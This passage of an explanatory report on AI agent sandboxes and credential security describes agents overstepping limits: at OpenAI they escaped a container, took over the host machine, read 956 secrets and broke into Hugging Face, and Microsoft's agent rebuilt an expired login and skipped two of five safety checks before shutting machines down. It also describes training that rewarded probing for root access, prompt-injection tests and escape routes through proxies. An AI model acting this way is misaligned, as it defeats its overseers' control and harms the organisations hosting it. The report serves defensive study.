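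The events of 19 July show why OpenAI's second round of repairs had to go much further than its first. Agents running on another unreleased model found signing material that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory anyone could read without logging in, and used it to become administrators again. Agents also exploited a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape Artifactory's container and become root on the host machine. From there they obtained credentials that let them read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud secret store, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. The package server's machine had ambient authority of its own, though few people would have thought of it as sensitive.

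On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and required research containers to run in microVMs, at first with no outgoing connections. It also cut off the containers' access to Artifactory, then removed the server from their environment. Two weeks earlier, it had taken away the agents' credential for the server but left the server in place. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use of the research model that drove the attack.

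Under the permanent rules, high-risk workloads may not access the internet, either directly or through another service. If they need internet material for a specific purpose, they can get it only from a service that supplies saved copies. Two separate sets of network rules apply to each high-risk workload, one at its sandbox and one across the cluster. OpenAI also says compromised services should not be able to change their own network limits, which matters because agents on 19 July had created new connections between the company's research systems and the internet.

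The ban on transitive access is probably the most important of these changes, because it addresses the route the agents used. The service that supplies saved copies still needs monitoring, because it is a shared server that agents can contact, as Artifactory was, and a flaw in it might give them a similar way out. But with the second set of network rules, one flaw should no longer be enough for agents to get out, and OpenAI has started using its own models to look for weaknesses in the arrangement.

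OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning to cover training and tests. It says the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That alert would have helped only if the responders had stopped the test, which they had decided not to do on 27 June. Under the new procedure, responders must pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

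### Would less authority have been enough?

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* argues that the intrusion is best understood as a problem of identities and credentials, which Delinea sells software to manage. It counts twelve steps in Hugging Face's account of how the agents gained access, and says that in ten of them the agents only read something, usually a credential, and in the other two they created tokens from what they had already read. The count is useful, but reading a credential can still depend on a software flaw. The agents could read the worker's environment only because of a flaw in the dataset software.

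Willison instead thinks the best models will find a software flaw if there is one and nothing restrains them. The agents' record supports him. They found several new flaws in Artifactory within weeks, and when OpenAI closed one route to the internet, they found another in two days. OpenAI had also removed the shared credential by then, so removing standing authority evidently wasn't enough.

But OpenAI had removed only some of the ambient authority. Artifactory was still connected to the internet, which made each new flaw in it useful to the agents. Without that connection, the same flaws would have given them control of only a collection of packages. That would still have been serious, since they also tried to replace a trusted test program there with their own version, but they would have needed another way to reach Hugging Face.

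The same reasoning applies to Hugging Face. Suppose its workers had held no secrets, could not reach the metadata service, and ran on nodes that could not request tokens for the storage driver. The agents could still have run commands on the workers, but would have needed another flaw to get any further. They might well have found one, as they did in the Linux kernel at OpenAI. But they would have had to find and exploit it before anyone noticed, and Hugging Face's staff would have had more time to respond. Time matters more when the attackers are agents. Willison quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

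OpenAI's report raises a third possibility, that the models' behaviour mattered more than what they could reach. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could be less than a hundredth of the rate under the simpler instructions it uses for research models. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI tested.

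This is a large effect, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and ExploitGym's own instructions already told agents to use only the specified flaw. The agents understood that rule and worked hard to get around it. Having many agents also weakens the protection. A hundredfold cut in the roughly 700 that joined the attack would leave about seven, and it took only one to find the user tokens and post them for the others. This calculation is crude, since a board with so few users might never have become useful.

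Training may also have taught the research model to look for unintended authority. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on a local website that offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, discovered that its browser was running as root, and used that access to change the time. The training system rewarded this as a success. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model. Leftover authority in a training environment can therefore do harm even if nothing goes wrong there, because the model may learn that searching for such access is rewarded.

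OpenAI can use its product instructions and automatic reviewer wherever customers use its models. It leaves such safeguards out of tests like ExploitGym because they would hide how well a model can hack, so nearly all the protection in those tests has to come from the sandbox and the systems it can reach.

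## Sandboxes that keep credentials outside

The agents at Hugging Face got production credentials by reading a worker's environment variables. Several companies now offer sandboxes that contain no real credentials. A credential proxy outside the sandbox adds the real credential to approved requests, so an agent inside can still use services that require a login.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox lets a program use a credential without holding it. A program that holds a key can send a copy to somebody else, who can use it from anywhere until its owner cancels it. If the program can only send requests through a proxy, it can do damage only while the sandbox is running, and only within the proxy's rules. How much safer this is depends mostly on those rules.

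### One request through Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes, which gives each coding agent its own microVM, is a useful example because Docker has published so much about its proxy. The developer first stores a key on her own machine, normally in the operating system's password store, according to Docker's *Manage credentials*. On a Linux machine without a password store, the key goes into a file protected only by file permissions.

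When the agent's program calls Anthropic's model, it expects to send an API key, so the sandbox gives it the placeholder "proxy-managed". The program sends the request with this text in place of the key.

Docker's proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks the destination against the network rules. It also checks whether the destination belongs to a service declared in the agent's kit, a packaged configuration that lists which addresses should receive a key and in which header. If the destination matches, the proxy fetches the real key, replaces the placeholder with it and forwards the request to Anthropic. The reply goes back into the sandbox, but the key stays on the host.

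The proxy adds keys only to encrypted requests. If the rules allow an unencrypted request, the proxy forwards it without the key, so nobody along the way can read the key.

An agent that printed its environment variables would find "proxy-managed" in place of the key, which is useless to an outsider. It might also find the location of a socket for the developer's SSH agent, a non-AI program that holds the private keys for logging in to other computers. Docker connects the sandbox to this socket by default. Code inside can't read the private keys, but it can use the SSH agent to sign with them, which is enough to log in to a server or upload code as the developer if the network rules allow the connection. Kits in Docker's newest format get the socket only if they request it, which is a better default because most fixes to a test don't need it.

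### The failing test in this sandbox

The developer with the failing test can share her project with the sandbox in two ways. With a direct mount, the agent edits her files in place, including build scripts that she may later run outside the sandbox. In clone mode, the agent can only read her copy and makes its changes in another copy inside the microVM. She fetches the changes when she is ready, so she can review them first.

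Until November 2026, she fetched them through a localhost port that required no login. Other accounts on the machine could use that port to read the project and its history, so Docker replaced it with a socket that only her account can use.

Neither mode hides the files already in the project folder. Developers often keep passwords there in a file called .env, and Docker's *Isolation layers* warns that the agent can read such files even in clone mode. The start command also shares the current folder unless she names another, so running it from her home folder would presumably expose all her saved logins.

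If the tests need a database, the agent can start one with the private Docker service inside the microVM. But the agent can't reach the libraries on her laptop, so it has to download its own copies. The sandbox therefore needs network access that the same task didn't need on her laptop.

| Channel | What Docker Sandboxes removes or narrows | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata service | Blocked unless a network rule allows its address | The machine's role, if somebody adds that rule |
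| Environment variables | Placeholders replace the keys that the proxy manages | Any secret that somebody sets inside the sandbox |
| Control sockets | A private Docker service replaces the host's | The SSH agent's socket, and outside tools that run on the host |
| Cached credentials | The home folder stays outside | Secrets in the project's files, and the use of stored keys through the proxy |
| Local and private network | No direct access to the host's network or to other sandboxes | Any service on the host that a rule allows |

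The outside tools in the third row are MCP servers. If the developer connects one on her own machine, it runs outside the microVM with the host's permissions and can start containers with the host's Docker service. Docker advises treating such servers as trusted. Docker also warns that its default list of permitted destinations is broad. One entry covers every Google service under a shared domain, though an agent may need only the AI models there.

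The proxy would have limited the Nx attack. If the agent had installed the malicious package in this sandbox, the malware would have found no npm token or saved GitHub login to copy. But if the developer had stored a GitHub token for the agent, GitHub's command-line tool would have worked inside the sandbox, and the malware could probably have used it to create a public repository in her account, as it did on real machines. The attacker could not have used a copied token two days later to publish her private repositories. The malware would have had to do that from inside the sandbox while it was still running.

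Docker makes a stored key available to every sandbox on the machine unless the developer limits it to one. The agent fixing the test could therefore use a GitHub token that she saved for another project. The agent would then have authority that nobody meant to give it, even though the token itself never enters the sandbox.

### What other makers leave inside

The sandbox for Google's managed agents does contain a credential, the narrow token for attached storage folders described earlier. Google Cloud handles skills from its registry the same way. It sends the login for an MCP server only to the address in the customer's configuration. Ordinary storage software can use a folder token directly, so Google doesn't need a proxy to rewrite each request.

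OpenAI advises customers who run the agent's environment on their own machines to create two keys. The application key can start sessions and use the model, and it stays outside the environment. The environment key goes inside, where code the agent writes can read it, but it only permits connecting an environment to OpenAI's service. For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, which works like Docker's proxy. Customers have to configure the broker themselves, so some will probably put those services' keys in the environment instead.

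Microsoft developed its design in response to the mistakes of its own Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs problems in customers' cloud systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running.) Two of the agent's engineers describe the mistakes in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). At first, the harness, the tools, the credentials and the model's code shared one machine.

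In an early test with no attacker, the agent's short-lived GitHub token expired while it was preparing a code change. To get around this, the agent read the harness's source code on disk, figured out how the login process worked, and asked a researcher to complete a new login. It then saved the new tokens to the same disk.

Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the harness wouldn't have helped, because an agent that shares a machine with a check can read, change or stop it. Microsoft moved the model's reasoning and the harness into a trusted runtime, and the tools and model-written code into a separate microVM. The agent can act freely inside the microVM, but it can't reach the software that supplies its credentials.

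Tools in the microVM ask for a login in the usual way and get a handle, a stand-in that works only through Microsoft's proxy. A handle is valid for one tool call, one destination and one approved operation, and stops working after one use. If the agent gets a handle to upload code to one repository, the proxy won't accept it for another. A handle is much narrower than Docker's placeholder, which works for any permitted request to a service for as long as the sandbox runs. It is the closest thing in these products to a capability in Hardy's sense, because it both names a resource and permits one use of it.

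Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about where the credential goes. In it, Microsoft calls credential theft "structurally impossible" and says that tools never handle tokens directly, but also says that a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. If the tool does receive a real token, any code in that process could copy it during the call. The engineers' account is more specific and may describe a newer version, so a customer would have good reason to ask which account applies.

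Anthropic also separates the agent's reasoning from the place where its code runs. In Claude Cowork, only the code runs inside the virtual machine, which gets a limited token for each session. Claude Code has an optional placeholder much like Docker's.

| Design | What code in the sandbox can read | What a copy would permit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | A fixed placeholder | Nothing |
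| Google's managed agents | A token for the attached folders | Access to those folders |
| OpenAI's recommended setup | A key for connecting environments | Connecting an environment, and no other action |
| Azure SRE Agent, as its engineers describe it | A single-use handle | Nothing |
| Claude Cowork | A limited token for the session | Whatever that token allows |

### Requests that the proxy should refuse but can't recognise

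A credential proxy is itself a deputy, since it holds authority that the agent lacks and uses it on the agent's requests. If the agent may open proposed changes on GitHub, the proxy adds the developer's token both to a proposal she asked for and to one caused by an injected instruction, because the two requests go to the same address in the same form.

At PocketOS, a proxy would have kept the cloud provider's token out of the files where the agent found it. But if PocketOS had let the agent use that provider through the proxy with the same token and no further rules, the proxy would have added the token to the deletion request too.

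Vercel, a web hosting company that sells a sandbox for running agents' code, lets customers restrict a credential by the request's path and method as well as its destination. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) gives the example of code that may submit results to one part of a service but may not read anything else there. These more detailed rules can stop an agent from deleting a database when its task is to read one, but not from pasting the contents of a .env file into a comment that it is allowed to write.

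Keeping credentials outside the sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing access it has been given. Microsoft had this problem with an agent that was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and shut the machines down without the last two checks. It did this through a permitted route, without stealing credentials.

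The engineers say the agent can currently read freely, needs a person's approval for every change, and can't delete anything. The product documentation also describes an autonomous mode in which the agent makes changes under its own identity. The engineers are building a separate guard program that would score each proposed action by what it does, what it affects and how current the evidence for it is, and let low-risk actions go ahead without a person's approval. They call this the least settled part of the design. The guard would be faster than asking a person, but it could misjudge an action in a way that a fixed rule wouldn't.

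A secret can also enter the sandbox through a permitted reply. Microsoft reports that its agent once found a customer's credential in the customer's own code. The agent repeated the credential in its report and stored it in memory with a reminder to leave it alone. The credential was then in two places that nobody would think to check when replacing it. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tools' output before the model reads it.

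Docker has a narrower filter. When its proxy inserts a custom secret (one that the developer ties to particular addresses), the filter looks for that secret in the reply and masks it. It recognises several common encodings, but Docker warns that a service could transform the secret in a way the filter misses. It also can't detect secrets that the proxy never held, such as a database password in a log.

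### A kit update that could redirect a key

A bug in the proxy can also send a key to the wrong place. On 30 November 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed such a flaw in Docker Sandboxes. Once a developer had approved a third-party kit, a later update to the kit could send her real key to an attacker, according to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*.

Docker introduced the approval step in version 0.43.0, in September. When a developer approved a kit's request for a credential, the software recorded the service and the addresses she had agreed to. But when the proxy later added the credential to a request, it checked only that an approval existed for that service, and it used the addresses in the current version of the kit instead of the ones she had approved.

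Kennedy tested this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. After he replaced an approved kit with a changed version, the proxy sent the key to the new address without requiring new approval. Deleting the sandbox didn't cancel the original approval. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), the log recorded an allowed connection but not the key sent over it. A malicious kit could also add its own server to the permitted destinations, so the network rules would not have blocked the transfer.

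This is almost exactly what happened to Hardy's compiler. The kit supplied the destination, and the proxy supplied the authority. The developer had agreed to let the kit use her Anthropic key at Anthropic's address, but the software let the kit use it at any address the kit named. If the approval had been a capability, it would have included the address, and changing the address would have required a new approval.

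Docker accepted the finding and fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. In a description reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker states that earlier versions "recorded approved credential destinations but did not enforce them". Docker scored the severity at 5.6 out of 10, and Kennedy scored it at 6.9. They disagreed about whether to count harm to the account behind the stolen key. Kennedy's view seems more useful to a developer, since access to that account is the main reason to steal the key.

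Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, and several things limited the danger. A developer had to approve the use of her key for that service and then run a malicious kit. By default, Docker Sandboxes installs kits only from Docker Hub, the company's own registry. In Kennedy's tests, a third-party kit couldn't pass as one of the built-in agents, which don't need separate approval. But updating the software doesn't cancel a key that has already leaked, and the leak wouldn't appear in the log, so developers who used third-party kits with an affected version would be wise to replace their keys.

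Even with this flaw, the attacker could get only keys for services that the developer had already approved. But the software recorded approvals by service, so her approval for one kit could apparently expose the same key to another kit. The design still exposed fewer credentials than an ordinary agent on her laptop, which could read every credential her account can read. However, it failed to provide the main protection it promised for the keys to approved services.

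### Leaks through approved servers

A proxy protects the keys it manages, but an agent may also hold private code or customer data, which egress control has to protect. In June 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) recorded that Docker Sandboxes checked web traffic against its list of permitted destinations but didn't check domain name lookups, so code inside could use them to pass data to an outsider. The outside teams had found much the same gap in Amazon's AgentCore. Docker now says lookups follow the network rules too.

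Vercel already filtered lookups. Its firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM. For most connections, it reads the destination's name from the unencrypted opening, checks it against the customer's rules, and passes the rest through without decrypting it. It decrypts traffic only for destinations where the customer wants it to add a credential or apply a more detailed rule.

In August, Tuttle wrote that untrusted code needs only one network path "that the security model failed to account for". His examples included a trusted package service that the code turns into a relay, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Vercel then announced a $1 million hacking challenge covering both the microVM and the network controls.

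On 12 October, the security startup AIR reported a path for leaking data that Vercel had missed. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data*, explains that the way some servers handle digital certificates could lead an approved server to contact an attacker's server and send it data. The sandbox would connect only to the approved server, so the firewall would not detect the leak.

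Vercel's reply is public only through AIR, whose co-founder, Niv Hoffman, said Vercel had told his team it needed time because it wasn't yet clear how to fix the problem. Vercel didn't immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but couldn't rule it out. AIR has a commercial interest in the subject, though its finding fits a pattern Vercel itself had described.

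The finding supports using a credential proxy as well as a network filter. A key that Vercel's firewall adds on the host never enters the microVM, so code inside can't send it out by this route. The attacker could get only what was in the sandbox, such as the project's code, the data the agent was working on, and any secrets left in files.

### Short-lived and single-use credentials

Making a credential expire soon also reduces its value to a thief. In Azure SRE Agent, the token for the agent's own cloud identity and its storage tokens last about an hour, and the software renews them automatically. The handle for each tool call can be used only once.

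Short credential lifetimes help most when a thief needs time. Most of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than a day later. If they had lasted only an hour, most of the attack's second wave would have failed. But a one-hour limit would not have saved PocketOS's database, which disappeared within seconds. Nor would it have stopped the agents at Hugging Face from sharing the worker's credentials, which they did within half an hour of taking them. An attacker inside the sandbox may also be able to get a new token each time the old one expires, just as the agent does.

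Docker Sandboxes can get a key from a password manager or a command-line tool on the host when the proxy needs it, and by default keeps the result for 55 minutes. This avoids storing a second copy and picks up a replacement key quickly. However, fetching a credential more often doesn't make it expire sooner. If the tool returns a token that is valid for a year, a thief could still use it for a year.

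An owner can also limit a credential to one stage of the work. A Docker kit can declare a key that only installation needs, and the proxy stops adding that key before the agent starts. Vercel lets customers change the network rules while a sandbox is running, so a workflow can reach a package registry during setup but have no network access once generated code runs. Both methods are easy to use when the work has clear stages. They suit open-ended tasks less well, because an agent may discover halfway through that it needs another package.

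Limiting a credential to a single task protects better than an expiry time alone, but someone has to decide what the task needs. In Microsoft's design, the platform can issue a useful handle only if it has information about which repository the agent is working on and which operation comes next. That is practical for a company that builds the harness, tools and proxy together, but a developer who connects an unfamiliar tool to Docker's proxy normally knows only which domain the tool uses. The next section describes research that tries to derive the permissions from the task.

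### What the proxy breaks

A proxy must decrypt a request to change its header, so programs in the sandbox have to accept the proxy's certificate in place of the real service's. Many companies have firewalls that also decrypt their staff's traffic, and the two systems can interfere with each other. In November 2026, Docker fixed errors that had stopped some people behind such firewalls from signing in. Its next release added a setting for firewalls that couldn't handle newer forms of encryption.

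Some programs ignore a computer's proxy settings. Docker still applies its network rules to their connections, but says it adds credentials for AI services only when a program uses the configured proxy. Vercel avoids this problem by redirecting connections even when a program ignores the proxy settings.

Not every service takes a single key in a single header. Docker replaces a custom placeholder only in specified headers, so a service that expects the key in the request body won't receive the real key. Swapping text isn't enough for AWS either, because the client normally uses its secret key to calculate a signature for each request, so the proxy has to create that signature itself. Some agents also check at startup that a key has the right format, so the developer has to supply a placeholder that passes the check.

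Docker's built-in GitHub credential covers GitHub's main sites but not its JavaScript package registry. A developer who needs a private package from that registry has to register a second secret, put its placeholder in the sandbox and edit the project's settings. Until a fix in November, a stored GitHub token could also cause some GitHub downloads to fail.

Fixes to the security rules can break working setups too. Docker released five versions in November, and one stopped adding custom secrets that had no list of permitted destinations. This was the right change, but anyone who relied on such a secret had to repair it. Another release could ask developers to confirm kits' permissions again. Such prompts are reasonable, but a developer who sees many may stop reading them.

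Microsoft's controls interrupt work when an agent needs a permission that its own identity lacks. The agent can then ask to use a person's permissions for one operation. According to Microsoft, only people with the agent's administrator role can agree to this, so an ordinary user has to find an administrator. An administrator may have far more access than the operation requires, so it's important that they read the request before approving it. The agent doesn't keep the administrator's credentials afterwards.

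Automated jobs are the hardest case, because nobody is there to approve a credential. If a kit needs a credential that no one has approved, Docker Sandboxes prints a warning and starts the sandbox without it, even when the kit marks the credential as required. Docker acknowledges this limitation and suggests creating the approval in advance. Withholding the credential is right, but it would be safer not to start the agent. Microsoft's agent rebuilt a login after losing a credential it needed for its task, and an agent that starts without one faces much the same obstacle.

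## Research systems that measure and limit an agent's authority

A sandbox can remove unintended authority only if somebody knows what the agent can reach and what the task needs. In 2026, one group of researchers measured what coding agents can do under each permission setting. Others built systems that work out permissions from the task and check every action against them.

### A catalogue of 599 outcomes

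The most detailed measurement is *AuthorityLens*, from September 2026. It counts outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, whereas permission settings usually refer to tools or commands. Blocking one tool achieves little if the agent can get the same result with another.

Of the catalogue's 599 outcomes, 107 concern the environment where the agent's code runs. In one of these, an ordinary account uses a privileged background service to change a host file that it has no permission to write to, which is the same power a mounted Docker socket gives.

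Each outcome has written conditions for the starting state, for success and for what must stay unchanged. A command that finishes without an error doesn't count as success unless those conditions are met. For example, the agent must get a file's actual contents when reading it, and deleting a folder must remove everything in it and leave the files around it intact. The researchers showed that every outcome was achievable in a controlled environment with made-up data and credentials.

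They then examined 13 configurations of Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. For each outcome, they looked for the smallest group of participants that could bring it about. A participant could be an agent, the user who approves its requests, or a second model that reviews them.

System authority is |*X_C*| / |*X*|, where *X* is the whole catalogue of outcomes and *X_C* is the set of outcomes possible in configuration *C*. Authority separation is the average size, over the outcomes in *X_C*, of the smallest group that can bring about each outcome. When Codex asks the user for approval, 597 of the 599 outcomes in the catalogue are possible. The agent can bring about 318 of them alone and needs the user for the other 279. System authority is therefore 597/599, and authority separation is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597, or about 1.47.

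| Configuration | Possible outcomes | Possible for one participant alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" mode | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan mode | 76 | 69 |

### Settings that promise more than they restrict

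OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool. But the agent can still edit files through its shell, so Plan mode allows the same 537 outcomes as Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes falls from 552 to 76. A developer could easily assume that two modes with the same name give similar protection.

Codex's full-access mode adds only two outcomes. It mainly removes the reviewer from the 279 outcomes that needed one. That matters less if the reviewer wasn't reading carefully, and *AuthorityLens* notes that people accept most permission prompts.

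Helper agents can hold more authority than their names suggest. OpenCode's Explore helper is meant for looking through code, but it can bring about all 537 outcomes alone. A Codex helper gets the same permissions as the agent that started it. Adding such helpers gives more agents the same power without adding a check on any of them.

Guardian, a model that can review Codex's requests in place of the user, is the clearest example of ambient authority. It runs under a "read-only" profile, yet it could produce 134 outcomes by itself, at least 27 of which changed something. In one test, it cancelled unsaved changes in a database through a connection that was already open, because the profile restricted files but nothing restricted the connection.

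The researchers also found a weakness in how Codex and OpenCode screen commands. Both products ask for approval when they detect certain risky deletions, but an agent could request the same deletion in a form that the screening missed. In Codex's two reviewed modes, the sandbox still protected files outside the project, because a sandbox blocks a deletion even when the screening fails to recognise it. OpenCode doesn't sandbox its shell, so the agent could delete those files without the user's approval. The researchers reported the problem privately to OpenAI and OpenCode in September.

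The study compares what agents can do with what their settings suggest, not with what a task needs, so these figures don't measure unintended authority directly. Each test supplies whatever credentials and system rights the outcome requires, so a high score doesn't mean a typical laptop has them. All outcomes count equally, so changing a terminal's tab spacing counts as much as deleting a folder. The totals for possible outcomes apply only to the product versions examined, and they are minimums because the researchers may have missed a route.

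### More power than the task needs

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites two measurements of excess authority. One vendor found that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and in another analysis, 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

Agents also tend to use authority they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, sometimes after a temporary failure. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that six of 11 agents did this more than 30% of the time across 544 scenarios. These were simulations in which a weaker tool was always enough, so they don't show how often agents do this in ordinary work.

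Labels that tell an agent how powerful each tool is help somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that the labels cut unnecessary choices of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. But most models tried the standard tools first and turned to the powerful one when those failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration, the share of scenarios completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Almost half the scenarios still had no safe result, so an owner who needs a firm limit has to enforce it outside the model.

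*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which are commonly used to build agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but none checks by default whether the particular values in a call are authorised. If an agent has a payment tool, for example, the software doesn't check by default who gets the money or how much.

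### AIRGuard's record of authority

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call before it runs. The guard's main rule is that material the agent reads may inform its decisions, but only the user or a trusted policy can authorise an action.

AIRGuard first puts each call into a standard form with four parts: the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it. It then compares the action with a record of the agent's current authority, written as

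*α* = (issuer, subject, scope, ttl, *A*, *G*).

In one published test case, an agent has to update a presentation using a skill that includes a script for adding slides. The script also inserts a hidden note from an attacker. The last two rows below follow the published log, and the other values are illustrative.

| Field | What it records | Value for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who granted the authority | The user |
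| Subject | Who may use it | This agent, in this session |
| Scope | Which targets it covers | The presentation and the skill's files |
| ttl | How long it lasts | Until the task ends |
| *A* | Which types of action it allows | Read, write and respond |
| *G* | What happens to an action it doesn't cover | Inspection before anything runs |

Suppose the agent now tries to run the script. The action type is "execute", which is not in *A*, so the record doesn't cover it. Even if the skill's instructions require running the script, a skill can't be an issuer. AIRGuard can give a later step a narrower record, such as one that allows only reading, but it can't add "execute" unless the user or a trusted policy grants it.

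AIRGuard also estimates how risky an action is and looks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a secret and then contacting an outside address. It can then allow the action, ask the user, isolate the action or block it. A high risk estimate can make the response stricter, but a low one can't authorise an action outside the record.

With AIRGuard, the script never ran in the test, while two rival defenses, ARGUS and MELON, let it run and insert the note. But the log shows that the two calls AIRGuard blocked were attempts to read the workspace folder. The agent then gave up, so the user didn't get an updated presentation. In two other published cases, the only blocked call was also a read. Some attacks may therefore have failed because AIRGuard obstructed the agent's work, not because it detected anything hostile.

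### What AIRGuard stopped and what it cost

Qin and colleagues used two test sets. AgentTrap has 91 attacks and 50 harmless tasks, mostly involving skills and helper files. DTAP-150 has 100 attacks and 50 harmless tasks in areas such as finance, law and coding.

| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AIRGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with AIRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3% and 5.5% | 88% and 84% |
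| AgentTrap, GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7% and 9.9% | 94% and 94% |
| DTAP-150, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% and 1% | 90% and 72% |
| DTAP-150, GPT-5.3-codex | 27% and 3% | 90% and 78% |

Across the four models in the study, the defense reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by at most four percentage points on AgentTrap but by 11 to 18 points on DTAP-150. Few companies would accept an agent that fails about one extra task in every six. The two rival defenses did worse on DTAP-150, where their agents completed only 42% to 60% of the harmless tasks.

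Qin and colleagues also tried putting AIRGuard's rules into the model's prompt without enforcing them. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, this cut the attack success rate only from 22% to 17%, while enforcement cut it to 4%. However, enforcement also lowered the task completion rate from 86% to 75%, which the prompt alone did not.

AIRGuard still depends partly on judgement. With the two GPT models, 17 AgentTrap attacks got past it, and in 11 it failed to recognise the decisive action as dangerous. It also has to check every action before it happens, so it can't control software that acts outside the tool calls it monitors.

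### CapScope's ceiling

CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String*, relies more on limiting the agent's authority for the whole task than on judging individual actions. It sets that limit before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.

In a separate call, a model is given the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software checks this prediction and sets it as a fixed limit on the agent's authority. The prediction can be wrong, but a hidden instruction that the agent reads later can't raise the limit.

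Each permission in CapScope is a pair, Cap[*e*, *φ*], where *e* is an effect (reading, writing or running a command) and *φ* is a test that the file's location or the command has to pass. When one agent hands part of the work to another, CapScope compares each permission requested for the second agent with the ceiling. It grants Cap[*e*, *φ′*] only if the ceiling contains some Cap[*e*, *φ*] such that *φ′*(*a*) implies *φ*(*a*) for every input *a*, so the new permission can't allow anything the ceiling forbids. CapScope stores these permissions outside the conversation, where the model can't read or change them.

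In the paper's example, which also involves a failing test, a developer asks for a repair to a project's login code. The ceiling allows reading the project, changing its source folder and running two checking tools. One agent runs the tests and another edits the code. A hostile test file then prints a fake official notice with instructions to replace a signing key in the source code with one the attacker knows.

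CapScope stops this because the agent that reads the message can run tests but can't write files. A list of forbidden commands or a single policy for the whole task wouldn't stop it, because the repair normally involves editing source code and both would have to allow that.

The researchers tested this with five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid instructions in five kinds of places, such as code comments and test output, and ran each of four setups 75 times with the model qwen3.5-flash.

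| Setup | Runs in which the attack worked | Successful repairs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for each task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary actions within the project. Even with CapScope, the model tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 runs, so it was still easy to mislead. All three successful attacks came through a project instruction file that the agent loads automatically. They worked because an agent's permissions were broader than its part of the job needed, or because the planted text had influenced which permissions it received.

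CapScope completed four fewer repairs, a modest loss that missing permissions only partly explain. Two of its seven failures happened because the ceiling left out a permission that the repair needed. In two more, an agent that couldn't write files proposed the right change, but the proposal never reached the agent that could. The other three had working code but ran out of time. CapScope took more than twice as long as the setup with ambient authority, partly because agents kept retrying blocked actions.

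Five projects with one bug each are a small sample, and the drawbacks could be much greater in a large project where nobody can predict at the start which files and commands the agent will need. CapScope can ask the user to approve a missing permission, but this feature was off during the tests.

### Authority that arrives later

A ceiling can also fail to cover authority that an agent gains through an approved action. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent with permission to start a cloud machine. The same approved request could produce a machine with a narrow read-only role or one whose identity has much broader permissions.

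One design lets an agent use a resource returned by a provider only after software has checked what that resource can do. In a test with Docker, it allowed both legitimate requests and stopped all 16 unsafe ones before any unauthorised container could start. The design would be useful for agents that set up their own machines, but it works only with services whose permissions the software can read reliably.

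*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) addresses the related problem that no single source describes everything a task should allow. Its system, IntentCap, combines the user's request with workflow instructions, tool descriptions and facts about the runtime. Each source may fill in only certain parts of a permission. The resulting permission is short-lived and, as in AIRGuard and CapScope, can only narrow what the user authorised.

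### Capsicum and capabilities in operating systems

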